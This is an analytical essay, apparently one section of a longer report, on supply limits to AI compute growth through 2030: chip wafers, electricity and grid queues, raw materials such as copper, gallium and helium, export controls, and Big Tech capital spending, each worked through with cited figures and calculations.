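Forecasts of this kind often fail because shortages raise prices, and higher prices fund new capacity and workarounds. Packaging is the best recent example. TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity almost fivefold in two years, and Counterpoint Research reports that Google and others are considering a competing packaging technology from Intel.

Signs of the same response appear elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's sales of equipment for memory factories will rise by about 75% in 2026. TSMC has raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to $60–64 billion and is converting 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production. Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan instead of waiting for a new one.

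But memory makers need factory space for new machines. They lost money in 2023 and built few factories in the following years, so Patel expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. ASML can increase production as planned in its existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call with investors. Increasing it much further would be harder because ASML's suppliers would have to expand too. Each EUV machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and the German company Zeiss has relatively few people who can make them. ASML still expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order machines for 2030.

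Manufacturers also remember earlier gluts. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in a single quarter. The lack of factory space may explain part of this, but caution would also be reasonable. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of future overcapacity, which could follow if AI spending slows just as the new factories open.

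High prices therefore shift wafers from one buyer to another within months, but take years to increase the supply. AI has grown quickly partly by taking wafer capacity from other products, which it can do only until it has most of that capacity. After that, if computing per watt kept improving 25% a year and wafer supply grew at the same rate, the computing capacity added each year would grow about 1.6-fold annually instead of 2.5-fold. This assumes that a gigawatt of chips still needs the same number of wafers.

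## Limits from electricity supply

Developers are struggling to find enough electricity to run AI chips in new data centres. They may lack energy, power or a connection. Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Power is the rate of use at one moment, given in gigawatts (GW). A connection is the line, equipment and permission that let a site draw power from a given date.

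A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so the site would add only 0.03%. Power plants that usually run below full output could generate that much. But the local grid also has to deliver the full gigawatt on a hot evening, when air conditioners are running and few plants have spare capacity. Even a region with plenty of spare capacity may need years to build a power line to the site.

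To convert yearly energy into average power:

average power in GW = TWh per year ÷ 8.76

### What data centres use now

Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 47 GW. Most such figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and that use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% that year.

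The IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little. *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, published in April 2025, put it at 945 TWh, an average of 108 GW. A year later the forecast was 950 TWh. The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised it to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

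Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports an IEA estimate that data centres have a power capacity of 120 GW, more than twice their average use in 2025. Part of the gap exists because some of that capacity opened only in 2026. Operators also fill new sites gradually, and often reserve a larger connection than they need at first. The IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI.

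Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would draw just over 10 GW, or about 20 GW with servers and cooling. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their total capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and it would reach about 50 GW if the sites were completed.

The largest single sites now need about a gigawatt. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the draw of a B200 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, at close to 2 kilowatts, and its speed at 2.27 times that of an H100. If the chips in Colossus 2 are about as efficient, its 1.1 million H100-equivalents need:

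1.1 million ÷ 2.27 × 2 kilowatts ≈ 0.97 GW

EPRI lists plans for much bigger sites, including Meta's Hyperion, which could eventually reach 5 GW, and a 2.2 GW campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic.

### Carrying the trend to 2030

World AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and computing per watt improves about 1.34-fold. Starting from 10 GW at the end of 2025:

annual growth in power = 2.5 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.9

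chip power at the end of 2030 = 10 GW × (2.5 ÷ 1.34)⁵ ≈ 225 GW

This figure is the rated power of the chips alone, while the IEA's 108 GW is the average power use of whole data centres. We can still compare them because two corrections roughly cancel. Including servers and cooling raises the capacity needed to 450 GW, but in the IEA's forecast for 2030, data centres use on average a little under half of their capacity, which brings the figure back to about 225 GW.

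If the present trend continued, AI alone would use twice as much electricity in 2030 as the IEA expects all data centres to use. According to Enlit World, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh that year, an average of 53 GW, which is less than a quarter of the trend figure.

| Assumptions for 2026–2030 | Average power at the end of 2030 | Yearly energy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
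| Computing grows 2.5×, efficiency 1.34× | 225 GW | 2,000 TWh |
| Efficiency grows only 1.25× | 320 GW | 2,800 TWh |
| Computing grows only 2.0× | 74 GW | 650 TWh |
| Computing grows only 1.7× | 33 GW | 290 TWh |

The second row uses the slower efficiency gain from the earlier calculation for EUV machines.

Chips with 450 GW of capacity would have to sit idle most of the time to use an average of 53 GW, which is about 12% of full power. No company would buy such expensive hardware and use it so little.

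The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused sites to triple in five years, or grow about 1.25-fold a year. Efficiency could improve faster than it does now, but it would have to double every year for computing to keep growing 2.5-fold a year within that forecast. EPRI's optimistic case is a 1.52-fold improvement a year, and part of that comes from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. That part would not help here, because H100-equivalents already count 8-bit operations.

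The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional web searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But operators use the chips freed by these efficiency gains for other work, and a task for an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

So either growth in computing will slow sharply or the IEA's forecast is much too low. The IEA expects 90 GW of new AI capacity in a little over four years, about 21 GW a year, but by the earlier estimate, the chips added in 2026 alone need 26 GW. In effect, the IEA expects the power capacity added for AI each year to stop growing about now.

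*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's main report on the subject, gives the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, a constraint separate from electricity, as one reason for this. It cites analysts who estimate that this supply can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. If AI capacity grew by 25 GW every year to 2030, it would reach 145 GW. Computing power would still grow about 1.8-fold a year on average, because each year's chips would be more efficient than the last.

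EPRI's projections for worldwide AI capacity in 2030 range from 60 to 140 GW. They already look low, at least in the near term. EPRI started from 10 GW in early 2025 and considered growth of up to 70% a year, which would have brought capacity to at most 17 GW by the end of that year. Actual capacity was roughly 20 GW.

Would the world have enough energy for the higher path? At 2,000 TWh a year, AI would use about 6% of the world's electricity, if total use keeps growing about 3.7% a year as the IEA expects for 2026 and 2027. AI would also account for about a third of the growth in electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add 12,000 GW of generating capacity in ten years, though much of it will be solar and produce nothing at night. A worldwide shortage of energy therefore seems unlikely to stop AI by 2030. It could not be far off after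 that:

years from the end of 2030 until AI needs all electricity = ln(34,300 ÷ 2,000) ÷ ln(1.87 ÷ 1.037) ≈ 4.8

The 34,300 TWh figure is the world's electricity use in 2030, assuming the same 3.7% growth. If the present trend continued, AI would need all of it before the end of 2035, so the trend has to end well before then.

The strain would also come earlier in some countries than in others. If half of the 450 GW were in the United States, the share EPRI assumes, that half would equal about 17% of the country's total generating capacity in 2025.

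### The power for one training run

Training the largest models puts a heavier load on one place. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI to forecast how much power the biggest runs will need. Their formula is:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

They assumed that training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Efficiency improves 33 to 52% a year and runs get 10 to 20% longer. With values near the middle of each range:

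4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42) ≈ 2.6

EPRI drew many random combinations from the three ranges, and in 80% of them power demand grew 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. At those rates, the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, up from about 0.1 GW in early 2025.

The central rate is higher than the 2.2-fold annual growth from 2018 to 2025 because EPRI expects the length of runs to grow more slowly. The largest runs already take about 100 days, and at 15% growth a year they would take 200 by 2030. A developer that cannot lengthen a run further can use more chips at once or settle for a smaller run. EPRI warns that smaller runs would make the forecast too high.

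The forecast does not include any limit on electricity supply. A 16 GW run would need more than half as much power as all American data centres used on average in 2023. The lower end of the forecast looks much more plausible. The largest site already needed about 1 GW in mid-2026, while EPRI's central rate implies runs of only about 0.4 GW by then. A single run doesn't have to use a whole site, but the sites are at least growing quickly enough. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would need about 3.3 GW at the B200's efficiency. A run of 10 GW or more would probably have to use several sites.

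### Queues for the grid

The longest waits are for grid connections. Spencer and Singh, Tom's Hardware and Dylan Patel give these times:

| What the developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data-centre building | as little as 8 months |
| Renewable power plant | 1–5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Transformers and gas turbines are in short supply for everyone, including the utilities trying to expand the grid. Several transformers must change the voltage of electricity from a transmission line before a large site can use it. Gas turbines burn gas to drive generators.

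More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This total is hard to interpret because it combines solar farms and batteries, which would supply the grid, with data centres, which would draw from it. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Demand from planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would also far exceed the peak that local grids can support. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of these data centres.

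Developers could look for places with more spare power, but so far most have stayed near cities. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) uses the IEA's satellite tracking to look at 21 large AI sites that developers are building in the United States. All but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants.

### Gas plants beside the data centre

Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Most who try this use natural gas and are in the United States. In June 2026 Kauf put the onsite gas projects in development for American data centres at 47 GW. By August the IEA had counted plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The August count may include plants that would supply data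 centres through the grid, so the difference between the two figures may not all be growth.

Developers' plans are a poor guide to how much onsite power will open. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's April report, says that developers had proposed 70 GW of onsite power of all kinds but were building only 5.6 GW. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030.

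A site that relies on its own plant also needs spare turbines in case one fails or needs maintenance. An AI data centre's power draw can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which makes it harder to supply. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, at a time when turbines are scarce. Batteries can smooth the swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

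Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, but manufacturers have been wary of building new factories for a boom that may not last. Some developers have installed jet engines instead, and these are running short too. Data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but the IEA expects the first reactors to start only around 2030.

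### Using less at the busiest hours

Grids are full for only part of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its use during those hours, or to switch to batteries, can connect before the utility has built everything needed to serve it at all times. The IEA estimates that such flexible connections, together with equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, could allow up to 1,600 GW of the waiting projects to connect in the near term. That figure, like the queue itself, includes power plants and storage.

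Using power flexibly costs a data centre's owner much less than waiting for a grid connection. According to Spencer and Singh, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips. If the owner writes off $45,000 over five years, each kilowatt costs $9,000 a year. Shutting down for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, wastes $90 of that, while a finished data centre that waits a year for its connection wastes the full $9,000.

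Inference is more flexible than training, according to a US Department of Energy report cited by EPRI, because an operator can send users' requests to another region when one grid is under strain. A training run on one site can only slow down or pause, which leaves all its chips idle together.

### Local opposition

Residents can stop a data centre even when the grid has room for it. Spencer and Singh cite Data Center Watch's count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. If that sum includes the chips, the projects total roughly 2 GW. A full year at the same rate would affect about 9 GW, which is large compared with the 21 GW of AI capacity that the IEA expects the world to add each year. Some of the delayed projects will presumably still go ahead.

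Many opponents blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The IEA has found no clear relationship so far between growth in data centres and electricity prices. A new data centre can lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity, because it helps to pay for existing lines and plants. If the utility has to build new ones and spreads the cost over all customers, bills go up. Rules that make data centres pay for the new lines and plants they need could therefore remove one cause of opposition, though not complaints about noise, water or land.

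### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting AI chips on satellites. Google announced a research project of this kind, Suncatcher, in November 2025. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time, and there are no nearby residents to disturb.

Basic physics allows it. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would need to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply 1 GW. The satellites would also have to get rid of the same gigawatt as heat, and in a vacuum they can only radiate it away. Each square metre of a flat radiator at 27°C emits at most about 0.9 kilowatts from its two sides combined, so the radiator would need an area of at least 1.1 square kilometres.

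Weight is a bigger problem. If the chips, panels and radiators together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and need 100 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. At $1,500 a kilogram, the launches would cost $15,000 per kilowatt, about a third of the price of a data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, they would cost $2,000 per kilowatt, which a buyer might gladly pay to avoid a five-year wait.

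Engineers would also have to keep the chips working without repairs and connect the satellites by laser. Models that fit on one satellite would suit this arrangement better than large training runs, which need very fast links between all their chips. Adding even 25 GW a year in orbit would take 2,500 such launches annually, so satellites are unlikely to relieve the grid much before 2030.

### Can buyers pay their way round the shortage?

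In its report on the *World Energy Outlook*, Tom's Hardware calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck. Patel instead thinks chip production will be the tighter limit by 2030.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, which is a good reason to doubt that its supply will limit AI. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt all year costs $876, while the data centre itself costs $9,000 per kilowatt each year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 9%. According to Spencer and Singh, an AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant, so even a company that built its own reactor would add just 10 to 20% to its costs. AI companies can therefore outbid almost anyone for electricity and afford generators that other industries would find far too expensive. The IEA's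 93 sites have grown roughly tenfold in two years, which suggests that this has worked so far.

But a company that pays extra for a turbine mostly takes it from a utility or another data centre, just as AI companies have taken memory from phone makers. Total supply grows only when manufacturers expand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas by 2030, which is about as much as the AI chips of 2026 need by themselves.

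The dispute may not matter much before 2028, because the memory shortage limits new AI servers to about 25 GW a year, roughly what the IEA expects power suppliers to support. It matters more from 2028, when TSMC's planned wafer output would be enough for up to 87 GW of AI chips a year if phone and PC makers got none of it. The IEA expects the world to add less than 30 GW of data-centre capacity a year, including capacity for uses other than AI. If chip and memory makers expand as planned, electricity is therefore more likely than chips to be the tighter limit in 2028 and 2029, contrary to Patel's view. Flexible connections are the most promising way to ease this limit, because they use existing plants and lines. New gas turbines can help less, because with a five-year wait, one ordered at the end of 2026 would not arrive until the end of 2031.

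## Limits from raw materials

Chip factories, data centres and power lines need raw materials, and a material can be scarce in three ways. The ground may hold too little of it, miners and refiners may lack the capacity to produce enough, or so few countries may supply it that one of them can cut off other countries.

Gallium, a metal used in some high-efficiency power converters, is plentiful in the ground, but China produces almost all of the supply. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), one of the US Geological Survey's yearly commodity summaries, estimates that the world's bauxite (the ore of aluminium) contains more than 1 million tonnes of the metal. Refiners produced only 900 tonnes in 2025, 99% of it in China, although they had the capacity to produce 1,700.

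Copper has many suppliers, and the bottleneck is mining rather than smelting. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025, and in 2026 the benchmark fee they charge for processing ore fell to zero because they were competing for scarce ore (IEA, *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, 2026). The IEA expects existing and planned mines to fall 25% short of demand in 2035. There is enough copper in the ground. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts reserves, the copper worth mining today, at 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate.

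Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, describes them as relatively abundant in the Earth's crust, though seldom concentrated enough to mine. Refining is the bottleneck in their supply. According to the IEA, mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but planned refineries there could process less than 40,000, and planned metal and magnet plants only about 18,000.

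### What AI hardware needs

The output figures below come from the Geological Survey. The shares for 2030 are IEA estimates, most of them cited in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. They compare the 2030 needs of all data centres with total demand or supply in 2024, so AI's own share would be smaller.

| Material | Main use | World output, 2025 | Data centres' share, 2030 | Largest suppliers |
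|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, transformers, cooling | 29 million tonnes refined | 2% | Chile (23% of mining), China (48% of refining) |
| Gallium | Power converters | 900 tonnes | 10–11% | China (99%) |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | No reliable total | No estimate | China |
| Helium | Cooling and leak detection in chip factories | 190 million cubic metres | No estimate | United States (43%), Qatar (33%) |
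| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives | 390,000 tonnes | 3% | China (69% of mining) |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers and light detectors in optical links | No figure; 1,100 tonnes of indium | No estimate | China (about 70% of indium) |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Reinforcing chip packages | No figure | No estimate | Japan |
| Ultrapure water | Rinsing wafers | Made at each factory | No estimate | Local |

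China has a larger share of rare earth separation and magnet production than of mining. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* reports that China separates about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes about 94% of the magnets that use them.

Indium phosphide will matter more if developers replace copper links between racks with optical ones. According to Geopolitical Monitor, no other material is commercially practical for the lasers and light detectors in these links. Displays use 60 to 70% of the world's indium, so laser makers could bid for a large existing supply. Making flawless indium phosphide wafers is harder than obtaining the indium, so indium output is a poor guide to how many wafers factories can make.

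Glass cloth has a similar manufacturing bottleneck. Its ingredients are common minerals, but the cloth under a large AI chip must expand very little as the chip heats up, and one Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of this grade. Supplies ran short in 2025 and 2026. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many AI chips the shortage delayed.

Chip factories make ultrapure water by purifying ordinary water on site, so it can be scarce only locally. Dylan Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply about 231,000 wafers per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Assuming, for illustration, that each wafer takes 10 cubic metres of water, the 26 gigawatts of AI chips expected in 2026 would take about 60 million cubic metres. A city of 800,000 people uses about that much at home in a year, at 200 litres per person per day. This is a small amount globally, but a few districts of Taiwan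 and South Korea have to supply most of it, even in a drought.

### Copper for a gigawatt

The IEA's estimate of 2% comes to 512,000 tonnes of copper for data centres in 2030. The agency also expects the world to add about 28 GW of data-centre capacity a year until then. Together these give a rough figure for each megawatt:

copper per megawatt = 512,000 tonnes ÷ 28,000 megawatts ≈ 18 tonnes

copper for the AI capacity added in 2026 = 18 tonnes × 26,000 megawatts ≈ 470,000 tonnes

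share of world output = 470,000 ÷ 29 million ≈ 1.6%

The first step combines a copper estimate from 2025 with a capacity forecast from 2026, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* cites much higher and lower estimates. The investment firm Sprott expects data centres to need 1.1 million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, which would be about 40 tonnes per megawatt at the same rate of building. The bank Macquarie expects only 330,000 to 420,000 tonnes.

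The next table applies both rates to the trend in which the power needed for each year's new AI chips doubles. The percentages are shares of the refined copper produced in 2025.

| New AI capacity | At 18 tonnes per MW | At 40 tonnes per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 26 GW (2026) | 0.5 million tonnes (1.6%) | 1.0 million tonnes (3.6%) |
| 104 GW (2028) | 1.9 million tonnes (6%) | 4.2 million tonnes (14%) |
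| 208 GW (2029) | 3.7 million tonnes (13%) | 8.3 million tonnes (29%) |

If the doubling continued, AI would need all the world's copper in 2031 or 2032, two or three years after it needed all the DRAM and EUV machines. Copper is therefore unlikely to be the first limit. These figures leave out the copper in power lines to the sites. CRU, a research firm cited by Tom's Hardware, attributes about 1.1 million tonnes of copper in new grid infrastructure directly to data centres.

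Data-centre owners can also afford much higher copper prices. Copper reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026, according to *The world's top 10 biggest copper mines*. At that price, even 40 tonnes per megawatt would cost $580,000, while a megawatt of data-centre capacity costs $40 million to $50 million in total. Doubling the copper price would add a little over 1% to that total. It would affect utilities more, because copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA.

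Gallium could run short sooner. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that data centres will need up to 10% of today's supply in 2030. If that projection also assumes about 28 GW of new capacity a year, building 208 GW in 2029 would take about three-quarters of current output. Refiners could nearly double production with existing plants, but almost all the spare capacity is in China. Engineers can also use silicon instead of gallium in many power converters, with some loss of efficiency.

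### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024. It restricted exports of indium in February 2025 and of seven rare earths in April, then extended the rare-earth controls in October. In November it suspended the October controls and the gallium ban for a year.

China exported 7,520 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36,656 kilograms in the same months of 2023 (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*). The European price of germanium rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October. China's exports of unwrought indium fell 72% in the year to September 2025 (Crangle 2026, *Indium*). In January 2026 the indium price in Rotterdam jumped from about $390 to $580 a kilogram, and a trader quoted by MMTA said the buyers responsible "didn't appreciate how small the indium market is".

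Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, argues that the United States coped well by replacing Chinese gallium with supplies from Japan, Germany and Canada, and by getting some of its germanium from recycling. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes. But by Schnebele's figures, producers outside China made only 9 tonnes of new gallium that year, none of it in Germany or Canada. The replacement supply must have been mostly recycled metal, old stocks or Chinese gallium that arrived through other countries. That kept American factories running, but it would not work for long if China enforced a ban on exports to all countries.

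The IEA reports that the rare-earth controls led a number of carmakers to cut production or halt it temporarily. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* found that European imports had rebounded, while American imports had not returned to their 2024 level. There seem to be no public reports of a comparable stoppage at a maker of AI hardware. One likely reason is that AI companies need small amounts and can outbid nearly everyone. At the 2025 import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's annual gallium output would cost about $520 million, roughly 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

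Countries can reduce their exposure to export bans by stockpiling materials and paying for other sources of supply. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost the countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. Building new supply is slower. Refineries outside the dominant country cost about 50% more to run on average, and gallium and germanium are by-products, so higher prices for them do little to increase mining of the ores that contain them.

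### The helium shortage of 2026

The most serious test so far began on 28 February 2026, when Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan in Qatar. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, the attack knocked out one of the world's two plants that make helium pure enough for chipmaking and removed about 30% of global supply. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked shipments.

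Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Helium has no good substitute in many of these uses. Taiwan was especially exposed to supply disruptions because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

*Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) gives estimates of identified helium resources that add up to about 40 billion cubic metres, enough for two centuries at present output. But most helium comes from natural-gas plants, and producers cannot raise output quickly. When the Iran war cut supply, spot prices more than doubled, and Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that the American supplier Airgas offered one customer at most half of its normal volume.

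By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). It could not have replaced all the lost helium, because in 2025 it exported 38 million cubic metres, while Qatar produced 63 million. Other users probably went without helium, as many could. In the United States, balloons and airships use as much helium as chips, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres combined.

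Any loss of AI chips from the helium shortage seems to have been too small to stop the growth in their supply by the summer. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) quotes a manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of semiconductor components, as saying in March that the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others. The IEA also mentions effects on chip manufacturing but does not quantify them. Broadcom's TPU shipments kept growing rapidly, but TSMC had made those processors about 16 weeks earlier, before the shortage or in its first weeks.

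The strikes did some lasting damage, cutting Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14% for up to five years. That loss is a little under 5% of world output. In *China's temporary helium export ban*, Hsiao (July 2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risk to ease soon. China produces less than 2% of the world's helium, so the ban itself should have little effect on volumes.

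The closure also disrupted the supply of sulphur, because about half of the sulphur traded by sea passes through the strait. Refiners turn sulphur into sulphuric acid, and a fifth of the world's copper production depends on that acid. China restricted its exports of the acid in May 2026, and the cost of producing copper and other metals rose.

### Mining, water and waste

Environmental critics object to AI's use of materials even if they never run short. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI's "embodied footprint", the damage from making its hardware and buildings, is already large and is growing. It cites the large volumes of copper and aluminium in servers, and the electronics industry's purchase of some of the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold it uses from areas of armed conflict. It acknowledges that data specific to AI data centres are limited.

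*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists habitat destruction, water pollution and carbon emissions as effects of mining. Each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete sooner. The discarded boards can contain lead, cadmium and mercury, as well as gold, silver and palladium that recyclers often fail to recover. Most of AI's water use, however, occurs while data centres are running.

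*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes most of the carbon emissions from making a graphics card to the processor and memory, and nearly all of the depletion of metals to the heat sink and circuit board. The paper estimates that making one H100 card emits the equivalent of 225 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running the chip at its full 700 watts would emit as much in about 30 days, if each kilowatt-hour causes 0.45 kilograms of emissions. Electricity use therefore accounts for much more of a card's carbon emissions than manufacturing does, while manufacturing accounts for much more of the metal depletion and toxic waste.

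A material can harm the environment without limiting AI's growth. Copper mining does a lot of damage, but AI's share of it is small and buyers can afford more. Escaping helium does almost no harm, yet a factory that runs out of it has to stop. Environmental harm limits growth only when someone makes the builder pay for it or refuses permission. The IEA links local opposition to data centres partly to environmental concerns, so water use and pollution could delay particular sites long before there is a worldwide shortage of any material.

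Recycling is the usual reply to the critics, but it reduces waste more effectively than it relieves shortages. The IEA expects recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from about 10% to nearly 20% by 2040. But suppose equipment lasts five years and the capacity added doubles every year. The equipment retired in a given year would then equal only 1/32 of the equipment added, so even perfect recycling would supply about 3% of the material needed. Recycling can supply much more once growth slows.

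Substitution can help sooner, though it often increases demand for other materials or for electricity. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables and is far more common, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity. Optical links save copper but need germanium and indium, and China is the leading producer of both. Data centres can save water by cooling their servers with sealed loops and dry air instead of evaporation, but this usually uses more electricity.

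## Limits from money

Most of the shortages described so far have reached AI companies as higher prices. When a supplier has sold all its output, the next buyer has to outbid someone else, so the price rises before anyone goes without. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing capacity rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI reported that by May the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

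Money is a separate limit when suppliers could build more but buyers can't pay for it, which would show up as unsold chips and falling prices. High prices alone don't show that money is the limit, because if the supply is fixed, extra money only moves chips from one buyer to another. In 2026 the signs pointed to supply as the limit instead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

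The two kinds of limit still interact, because a budget buys less hardware when prices rise. If hardware prices rise 20%, a company that spends 77% more gets only 48% more hardware.

### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres that AI companies rent. Their capital expenditure (capex) was about $410 billion in 2025. After the four companies reported their first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware put their planned capex for the year at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. The table shows how the plans changed, in billions of dollars.

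| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out Oracle, smaller cloud companies and China. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output.

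In their October results, Amazon and Alphabet gave no figures for 2027, but Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion. Epoch AI reached a similar figure in June by extending the trend. Bank of America has the highest estimate and thinks capex could reach $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that covers the same four companies, it means growth of about 60%, slower than in 2026.

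### Seven trillion dollars in 2030

If capex kept growing 77% a year:

capex in 2030 = $725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion

The next table compares this path with the world economy. It assumes that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year including inflation, and that a quarter of it goes to investment of all kinds, from houses to power plants.

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Share of world output | Share of world investment |
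|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% | 19% |

If the trend continued, four companies would be making almost a fifth of the world's investments by 2030 and all of them by about 2033. The trend therefore has to end by then unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. Spending $7 trillion in 2030 would be possible only if savers moved trillions of dollars out of other investments or people consumed less.

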